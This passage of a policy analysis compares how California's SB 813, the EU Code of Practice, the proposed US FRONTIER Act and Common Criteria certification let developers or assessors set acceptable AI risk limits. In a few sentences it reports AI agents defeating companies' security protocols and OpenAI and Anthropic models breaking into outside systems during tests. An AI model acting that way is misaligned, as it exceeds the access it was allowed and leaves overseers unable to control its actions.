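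California may soon give IVOs a larger role. On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites attempts to create bioweapons with AI and agents that defeated companies' security protocols. The order moves the deadline for publishing IVO criteria up to 1 May 2027 and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for key work on the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger measures, due by 16 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the proposals, which include placing an IVO inside each frontier company and verifying companies' safety frameworks against standards that an IVO deems adequate.

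The framework proposal would address the main weakness of SB 53 by letting an outsider reject B's limit of 50, not just check that B kept to it. But if B could choose the IVO, it would look for one that considered 50 adequate. Such shopping would be more valuable under a mandatory system than it is under the voluntary law.

### Revoking licences, separating pay and assigning assessors

Defenders of regulatory markets can answer that the state would withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. The 2025 draft let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm or if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete. The signed law doesn't require the agency's procedures to cover either ground. The grounds they must cover include misleading applications, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and failures to follow "appropriate standards". The last could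 apply to an IVO whose tests are too easy, but only if the agency first decides what an appropriate test is.

Revoking licences after a disaster would be a weak deterrent, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose two IVOs have five clients each. The stricter IVO's clients each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the more lenient IVO's clients each have a 1-in-100 chance. The lenient IVO would still have an 86% chance of going three years without a catastrophe, compared with 98.5% for the stricter one. The agency would learn more by retesting a sample of the models each IVO had approved, using the same test for all of them, and could then identify a lenient IVO before anyone was hurt.

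Like the Illinois law, SB 813 forbids developers to tie an assessor's pay to the findings. This bars developers from paying more for a favorable result, but an IVO that fails a client can still lose next year's contract. Developers can also support assessors in other ways. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free. METR ran the investigation with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. None of this shows that OpenAI influenced the findings, but few independent assessors could pay such costs themselves.

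A stronger remedy is to stop developers from choosing their assessors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this approach in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

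SB 813 lets developers choose their certifiers. A rule that assigns certifiers instead can be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required only a study of the idea.

In Gujarat, the same legal limit also applied to every plant, so it was clear when an auditor's report was false. California's IVOs have no such shared limit. If California assigned IVOs at random but let each set its own criteria, B would pass with an IVO that allowed 50 failures and fail with one that allowed 10. B could no longer choose a lenient IVO, but its result would depend on which IVO it was assigned. Random assignment would give comparable verdicts only if the IVOs also shared a minimum standard and a way of testing against it.

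## The EU Code of Practice: a common template with limits set by each developer

Under the European Union's AI Act, one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, oversees the developers of the most advanced models. Most of these developers have agreed to follow the same procedure for managing risk, set out in a voluntary Code of Practice, but each still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026.

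### Four duties and a voluntary code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which broadly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, but a developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission lists four duties for these developers:

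- evaluating the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from attack and theft

The Act does not specify how much risk may remain once a developer has done all this. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months turning the duties into a procedure, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The AI Office can therefore find that a developer broke the law even if it followed every step.

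A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments and may take those commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

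Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, objecting that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI has therefore made the same safety commitments as the full signatories. Meta has to design its own way of proving compliance, which makes it harder to compare with the others.

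### What every signatory must do

Besides looking for other systemic risks, all signatories must assess these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This requirement closes some of the gaps between the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework omits persuasion and Anthropic's has no cyber threshold, but both companies must cover these risks somewhere to follow the Code.

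Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the signatory itself must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, two checks that an outside auditor might make instead.

For each model, the developer also files a report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report must contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can file an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later.

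Independent outsiders must test the model as well. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, exempts a developer if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluators, who test the model but do not certify the framework.

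The Code comes closest to a common minimum in its rules on securing model weights. Every signatory must protect the weights against insiders and against an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. Developers may replace the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives. A developer is exempt from these rules only if an openly downloadable model is already more capable than its own.

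### Cyber risk from identification to release

The Code sets no equivalent minimum for the danger a model poses once customers can use it. The table shows how the chapter applies to the risk of cyberattacks.

| Step | Fixed by the Code | Set by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Every signatory must assess cyberattacks | Nothing |
| Write scenarios | Scenarios must show how the harm could happen | Their number and detail |
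| Test the model | Tests must be state of the art and include open-ended testing | Which tests to run |
| Estimate the risk | The estimate must cover probability and severity | The method and the format, from a word like "moderate" to a range in euros |
| Define risk tiers | Tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities and include one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins and which safeguards it requires |
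| Add a safety margin | The margin must allow for rising capabilities, flawed tests and failing safeguards | Its size |
| Decide whether to proceed | The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |

The developer has more freedom at the later steps, which decide whether it can release the model. Its earlier choices also affect what the common rules require. For example, testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's scenarios. This should stop a developer from using weak testers to get a reassuring result. But the developer writes the scenarios, so one that includes only amateur criminals could meet the rule with less skilled testers than one that also includes professional gangs.

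The choice of safety margin alone can determine whether a developer may release a model. Suppose developers A and B sign the Code and place their top cyber tier at 6 completions in 10 attempts at the same simulated attack. A sets a margin of 3 completions, so it must act once a model succeeds 3 times. B sets a margin of 1, so it must act at 5 successes. If each has a model that succeeds 4 times in 10, A must strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk before proceeding, while B can release its model as it is. Both have followed the Code if their margins are "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk.

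METR (2025) turned this structure into a model framework for developers to complete. It draws mainly on the chapter and combines example wording with placeholder sections. Two companies could complete it and end up with very different limits.

### How the AI Office can reject a developer's limits

Unlike an Illinois auditor, the AI Office can assess both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The Code requires signatories to explain why their tiers and margins keep risk acceptable. SaferAI's researchers found that none of the frameworks they scored in 2025 demonstrated this. Signatories may have given the AI Office fuller explanations than they published, but if they have not, the Office could object that their explanations are inadequate without first deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

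It could also object fairly easily to tiers that are missing or can't be measured. A developer that says it will act on "serious" cyber abilities without saying how it would measure them has not followed the Code.

A clear but lax limit is harder to reject. The chapter repeatedly requires risks to be "acceptable", but its glossary does not define the word. If B explained its small margin carefully, the AI Office would have to argue that the margin was too small for the risk, and could use A's file as evidence. The Code requires frameworks to be state of the art, which it defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. A's stricter margin might therefore help show that B's framework was not state of the art. But this comparison would no longer help if A and the other developers relaxed their margins too.

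If discussions with a developer fail, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, require stronger safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. But the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, not just a departure from the voluntary code, and the developer could argue that it met its duties another way.

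### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had been holding technical discussions with developers for a year before it gained these powers, and the European Commission still describes such talks as its first choice. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, which can lead to an investigation.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of that data or joined the informal talks. The other covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. These safety topics belong mostly to the part of the Code that is the same for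 every developer. The published descriptions do not mention risk tiers or safety margins, so they give little indication how the Office would judge a lax limit.

The Commission became more forceful in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during tests. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its judgements would then depend less on the tests that developers choose, and it could run the same test on A's and B's models.

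The AI Office may not have enough people for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter had endorsed a call for 100 people in the safety unit alone. The think tank Pour Demain also found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

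### Standards that could replace the Code

Developers can rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, a developer that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Act has the same rule for systemic-risk duties. A harmonised standard would therefore give developers more legal protection than the Code does.

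No such standard is close, and by early 2026 the Commission had not asked for one on general-purpose models. Work on other parts of the Act suggests it would take years. Standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were so late that the EU postponed the rules that depend on them. The main obligations now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

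International standards could replace parts of the Code sooner, because its drafters allow signatories to rely on them where they cover the same topics. But the general standards that Ziosi and colleagues compared with developers' frameworks also let each organisation choose how much risk to accept. If one of these standards replaced the Code, developers would follow a procedure written by someone else but still set their own limits.

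The Commission can also give the Code "general validity" across the EU. This might leave Meta and other non-signatories with no other way to show compliance, though the Act does not specify the effect. If the Code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Neither option would automatically produce a common limit, since the Commission would still have to choose one.

### What a process template gains and loses

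The argument for letting developers set the limits is that a required procedure stays useful when the technology changes. The Commission will consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years, so a cyber limit written into it in July 2025 might have stayed in force until 2027, even though it would have been written before any model had completed AISI's simulated network attack. The Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art tests does not have to be amended when an old test becomes too easy.

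A template also restricts how developers use their freedom to set their own limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories set their limits in advance, so they cannot adjust them to suit a particular release. This is an advantage over deciding case by case, but the protection is weaker than it sounds. A developer must approve its first framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but the Code does not clearly apply that deadline to later changes. B could apparently relax a limit shortly before a release if it recorded the change and its reasons. The AI Office would receive the new version within five business days, possibly after the release.

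The AI Office receives every signatory's framework and test results under the same headings, so it can see that A's margin is three times B's. A hospital choosing between A and B cannot see this, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The hospital can conclude that both companies follow the same steps because both signed the Code, but it cannot tell from this which model is safer.

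The AI Office could make up for this by judging every developer's limits against the same unwritten standard. That may be practical for a small group, and the drafters assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. With 15, the Office would have about three safety staff for each. But the drafters also warned that, unless the Commission narrows the rules, the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Office would then have to review far more justifications one by one, and developers would find it hard to predict which limits it would accept. A published minimum would let the Office reject the weakest limits quickly and spend its time on the difficult cases.

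A template can include such a minimum, as the security rules do. The drafters specified an attacker's size, budget and time, and let developers choose how to defend against that attacker. They could also adopt a minimum for cyber risk like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, although it would probably need revising more often than every two years. For biological weapons, researchers have not found a defensible number, so it is easier to defend the Code's current approach of requiring each developer to state and justify its own limit.

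## The FRONTIER Act: federal minimum requirements and two separate checks

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide the writing of the standard among government, developers and certifiers. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each developer would still write its own framework. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed it. For the very largest developers, a licensed IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough, using methods that the IVO proposed and the department approved.

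The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft required developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That auditor would have assessed both whether the developer followed its plan and whether the plan was adequate, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, assigns these checks to different assessors and applies the adequacy check only to the biggest companies.

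### Three sizes of developer

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO to assess adequacy |

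All three groups must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The spending test brings in companies that the state laws miss. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI is far below the states' $500 million revenue threshold, but it would count as large under the federal bill.

The revenue test for very large developers works against this, because a company that spent $30 billion in three years but sold only $4 billion of products would be exempt from the adequacy assessment, however dangerous its models were. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them.

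### What the federal minimum might contain

A new under secretary for AI security would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them at least once a year. The requirements would have to cover nine topics, including risk thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and internal governance. These topics are close to the ten in the Illinois law.

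The bill doesn't specify how demanding these requirements would be. The under secretary could require only that every framework state how often safeguards may fail, and developer B could then keep its limit of 50 in 1,000. Or the department could cap the limit at 10 in 1,000, and B would have to rewrite its framework. The text refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that developers would choose them, but it doesn't prohibit the department from setting a cap. Much of the bill's effect therefore depends on a regulation that officials would have to write within six months and that would address questions researchers have only partly answered.

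The Act also has an enforcement gap. The section that creates the fines lists the nine topics but does not mention the department's regulations, so it is unclear whether the government could fine a developer whose framework covered every topic but fell below the federal minimum. The compliance audit might not catch the shortfall either.

### How the two checks would work together

Much of the compliance audit's wording comes from Illinois, including the question of whether the developer has "substantially complied". The federal version gives auditors access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The fines are much larger, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If developer A kept a model on the market for 100 days after breaking its own limit, and a court treated each day as a separate violation, A could owe $100 million.

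By themselves, fines of that size would give A an even stronger reason than in Illinois to loosen or delete its limit. The adequacy assessment makes either change harder for a very large developer, because an IVO would examine the weaker framework and could report that it no longer kept risk acceptable. Smaller developers would have the same incentive, with only the federal minimum to restrain them.

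The IVO would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any deficiency. The IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were enough. If the IVO later concluded that new evidence undermined a favourable finding, it would have to say so within seven days. Developers would publish the regular reports with redactions.

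A developer could apparently respond to a damning report by saying it plans to do little, and then carry on as before. The bill sets fines for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to reply, but none expressly for rejecting its advice. The department could make some corrective actions mandatory by regulation. Otherwise, the government's main remedy is an emergency order restricting the model, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill and also sponsored California's SB 813, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a risk becomes that severe.

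### Benefits against catastrophes

The IVO assesses whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Unlike the state laws, the bill therefore contains a test of how much risk is too much, but the test does not set the same limit for every developer.

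Suppose A's model is a specialised product worth $2 billion a year to its users, with expected harm from catastrophes of $3 billion a year. B's model is worth $60 billion a year, with expected harm of $40 billion. On a simple reading, the test allows more danger from a more useful model, so A fails and B passes, even though the expected harm from B's model is more than thirteen times as large.

B would also pass without taking cheap precautions. If it could spend $1 billion on better safeguards and cut the expected harm from $40 billion to $5 billion, society would be $34 billion better off, so an economist would normally recommend the safeguards. But the definition requires only that benefits exceed risk, which they already do. An IVO could still recommend the safeguards as good practice, but B could answer that its existing level of risk was legally acceptable.

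Another difficulty in weighing benefits against harm is that all of a model's anticipated benefits seem to count, while harm counts only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as under the state laws. Most of the extra cybercrime in Anterola and colleagues' estimate came from small, high-volume crimes. None of these crimes would come near $1 billion on its own, so an IVO could leave them out.

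The federal definition of catastrophic risk is wider than the states' in one respect. It includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, even when a human directs the attack.

The case for weighing benefits is reasonable. A limit on risk alone could block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered, and governments routinely compare costs with benefits when they regulate medicines or roads. But drug regulators can look at trial results for both benefits and risks, whereas the benefits and worst risks of a new AI model are forecasts.

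### Could two IVOs disagree?

Two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even if they were equally honest and had the same test results. For example, a model might be expected to bring benefits of $50 billion a year but also might help someone start a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If one IVO put the yearly chance of that pandemic at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year and the model would pass. If another put it at 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $100 billion a year and the model would fail. It would take a long time to learn which estimate was right, because such a pandemic would be rare even at the higher one.

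The disagreement grows if an IVO considers human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction would amount to $80 trillion in expected harm, enough that almost any model would fail. A 1-in-10-million chance would amount to $8 billion, which a popular model's benefits could easily outweigh.

The definition also leaves IVOs to decide whose benefits count and over what period. They would have to judge, for example, whether a possible cancer drug in 2040 justifies a risk in 2028. The definition doesn't specify a baseline either. If a rival already sells a similar model, an IVO could count the new model's whole benefit and risk, or only how much each differs from the rival's. An IVO that used the rival as its baseline for one but not the other could reach almost any conclusion it wanted.

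Supporters see some variety in methods as a strength. Fathom says the bill sets "one public standard" while leaving competing verifiers free to improve their methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law, since capabilities and best practices change. Both are right that a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. But IVOs could improve their tests of a model without each having its own way of valuing a human life or a future medicine, and the department could standardise those assumptions with little harm to innovation.

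The bill lets it do so by setting minimum requirements for assessments, rejecting any IVO's plan that has an inadequate element, and ordering a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. If it had a second IVO reassess a sample of models without seeing the first verdict, it would learn how often the verdicts differed and why. That would also help expose lenient IVOs, which matters because developers could choose their assessors under this bill, as in California.

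The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models failed to reach acceptable levels, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This requirement is stronger than anything in SB 813, but the department would still need its own view of what was acceptable before it could call an IVO's approval a mistake. Lawsuits would also do little to discipline careless IVOs, because the bill protects them from liability for catastrophes except for wilful misconduct.

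### Rival proposals

Other proposals in Washington differ most on whether the government itself should set the acceptable level of risk.

| Proposal | Who sets the level | Who checks developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce sets a minimum; IVOs apply the benefit–risk test | Auditors for compliance, IVOs for adequacy |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts |
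| ARI's blueprint | Federal government | Government, with private verifiers for compliance |
| Common hazard scale | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No common risk limit in the published summary | Registered outside evaluators |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Unspecified in the sponsors' announcement | Outside reviewers |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her framework on 7 October. MeriTalk reports that under it, NIST would write risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers met the federal safeguards. This would bring the United States closer to common criteria than the FRONTIER Act would, because auditors would assess every developer against the same federal document.

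ARI also wants frameworks to meet federal standards, and would have the government perform "the primary assurance function". Private verifiers would check compliance under government supervision, and their findings would inform the next round of standards, so the minimum requirements could become stricter as verifiers learned more. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to check all developers in each area of risk, such as biological weapons. This would prevent two verifiers from reaching opposite verdicts on similar models, but if a verifier consistently missed a problem, it would miss it at every developer.

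*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, like the levels used for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. That is a short deadline. In biology, researchers have so far failed to find a defensible threshold, so the agencies would have to find one themselves or use a provisional one and correct it later.

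Anthropic's draft bill relies more on developers than the FRONTIER Act does. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, and undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

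The company's position has since shifted, at least in outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing their models further. These thresholds would be common criteria if the government set them, but if each developer set its own, the law would only make existing frameworks compulsory.

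Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of their SAFE AI Act eleven days earlier. The act would require frameworks, incident reports and an outside check. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stronger protections. Such a law can still let each developer decide how much risk to accept.

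### One federal rulebook or a floor for the states

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 813 might partly survive, because it does not oblige developers to hire an IVO.

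The July bill's restriction on state laws is narrower than the June draft's, which would have blocked all state laws specifically regulating the development of models. But the draft's restriction would have expired after three years, while the July bill's has no end date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected that even a three-year freeze is "a lifetime in AI" at a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking the Senate for government-set standards and for stronger state laws to be preserved.

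Trahan accepted part of this criticism on 19 November. Her revision would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the announced changes concerns the benefit–risk test.

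Courts may struggle to decide whether a state or federal law is more protective. Suppose a state caps safeguard failures at 10 in 1,000 but requires no adequacy assessment, while the federal rules require an assessment but set no cap. If judges compare the laws as a whole, they have to weigh the cap against the assessment. If they compare them rule by rule, developers must meet the strictest state or federal rule on every point. The second reading is easier to apply and gives states more power to raise standards, but it also lets requirements vary from state to state again.

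### Cost, capacity and incumbents

The technology industry's main complaint is about that patchwork. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argues that inconsistent rules burden smaller companies most and may drive some services out of certain states. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, similarly calls a patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating.

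CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general (there were 131 new ones in 2025), so it is little help in estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

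That cost looks modest for most of them. A company at the lower spending threshold for a large developer spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so an audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, for about $1 million, would add 0.3%. For a very large developer, even $5 million a year in assessments would come to no more than 0.15% of its AI spending. The burden is heavier relative to revenue. A start-up that only just passed the revenue test, with about $17 million a year, would pay 6% of its revenue for the same audit.

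The bill's supporters reply that the thresholds protect small firms. In a statement released by Jay Obernolte's office, one supporter says that tying coverage to large research investments lets smaller innovators build products "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". This answers the objection for companies that never train frontier models, but it is less persuasive for a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, because that company could reach the spending threshold years before it had much revenue. The benefit–risk test might also favour established companies, since a developer with hundreds of millions of users can point to larger benefits than a newcomer with an equally dangerous model.

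A shortage of assessors could be a bigger problem than their fees. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that an independent private assurance market does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would delay the adequacy requirement until a year after the department licensed the first IVO with room for a client. After that, every very large developer would need an IVO, even if only one was still in business. Congress's audit office would report on the market each year.

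A queue for IVOs would delay reports but not necessarily products, because the bill does not require a favourable assessment before release. Cantwell's framework does require audits before release, so the same queue could delay models, and rich companies could reserve the best auditors in advance. Moving the work to government, as ARI proposes, would avoid competition for private assessors but not the shortage of experts. The EU's AI Office already faces that shortage, even with one set of rules and few developers.

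### Prospects in Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By 1 December he had not signed on to fellow sponsor Trahan's changes to the bill, and she was considering going ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. If the bill does not pass before a new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

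Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump prefers "self-policing". In September, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external safety audits. If he vetoed a binding law, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

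## IT security certification: vendor-written claims and shared protection profiles

The proposals before Congress have no track record, but governments have already tried both vendor-written and shared standards for certifying the security of IT products, under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. The capitalised name refers to the standard ISO/IEC 15408, which contains a catalogue of possible security requirements and a framework for stating them. It does not determine which requirements a particular product must meet, so for years vendors could largely decide that themselves.

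### How a product gets a certificate

A vendor first writes a security target, which describes the product's security functions, its intended environment and how thoroughly the vendor wants a laboratory to test it. The vendor can write the target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7, indicates how much analysis and testing the product went through, not how demanding the requirements were. In this respect it resembles the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits.

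In the United States, NIST accredits commercial laboratories to do the testing. The vendor chooses a laboratory and negotiates the price. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), now run by the National Security Agency (NSA), reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Other countries accept these certificates under a mutual recognition agreement, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each market. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 22 member countries, of which nine issued certificates and the rest only accepted them. At the time, the agreement covered levels 1 to 4.

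In this scheme, developer B's limit of 50 safeguard failures in 1,000 would be part of its security target. A laboratory could evaluate B at level 7 and conclude with great confidence that B meets that limit. Developer A might have only a level 2 certificate for its limit of 1 failure in 1,000. A buyer who assumed that a higher level meant a safer product would choose B.

### What vendors could leave out

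Under the original US rules, a vendor did not have to use a protection profile. One blog post, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), observed that profiles had not caught on as their designers expected, partly because writing one took independent groups a lot of time and effort.

Vendors could also narrow the scope during the evaluation. GAO reported that if a laboratory found flaws in a security feature, the vendor could withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. The vendor had to fix only the flaws in the remaining features. A vendor whose product had ten security features, three of them flawed, could therefore get a certificate for the other seven and still sell all ten.

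The committee that sets US policy for national security systems warned that a certified product was not necessarily secure. Certification meant only that the product met the claims in its security target, which agencies were supposed to read to see whether those claims suited their needs. Slides from ACSAC (2005), a computer security conference, set out a different expectation, that evaluators should test whole products in their normal configuration and environment.

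### The Windows 2000 certificate

Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, with an additional requirement for fixing flaws. Microsoft claimed that Windows 2000 conformed to a shared profile written by the NSA, so the case also shows how common criteria can fall short.

NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) was meant for places where the main danger was "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It was not meant to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. It assumed that:

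- users would cooperate in a benign environment
- administrators would be competent, careful and honest
- the building would keep unauthorised people away from the equipment
- every connected system would be under the same management and follow the same security policy

The last assumption rules out an ordinary internet connection. The NSA had derived the profile from a class of requirements in the 1985 US military criteria, and the profile included no requirements specific to networks.

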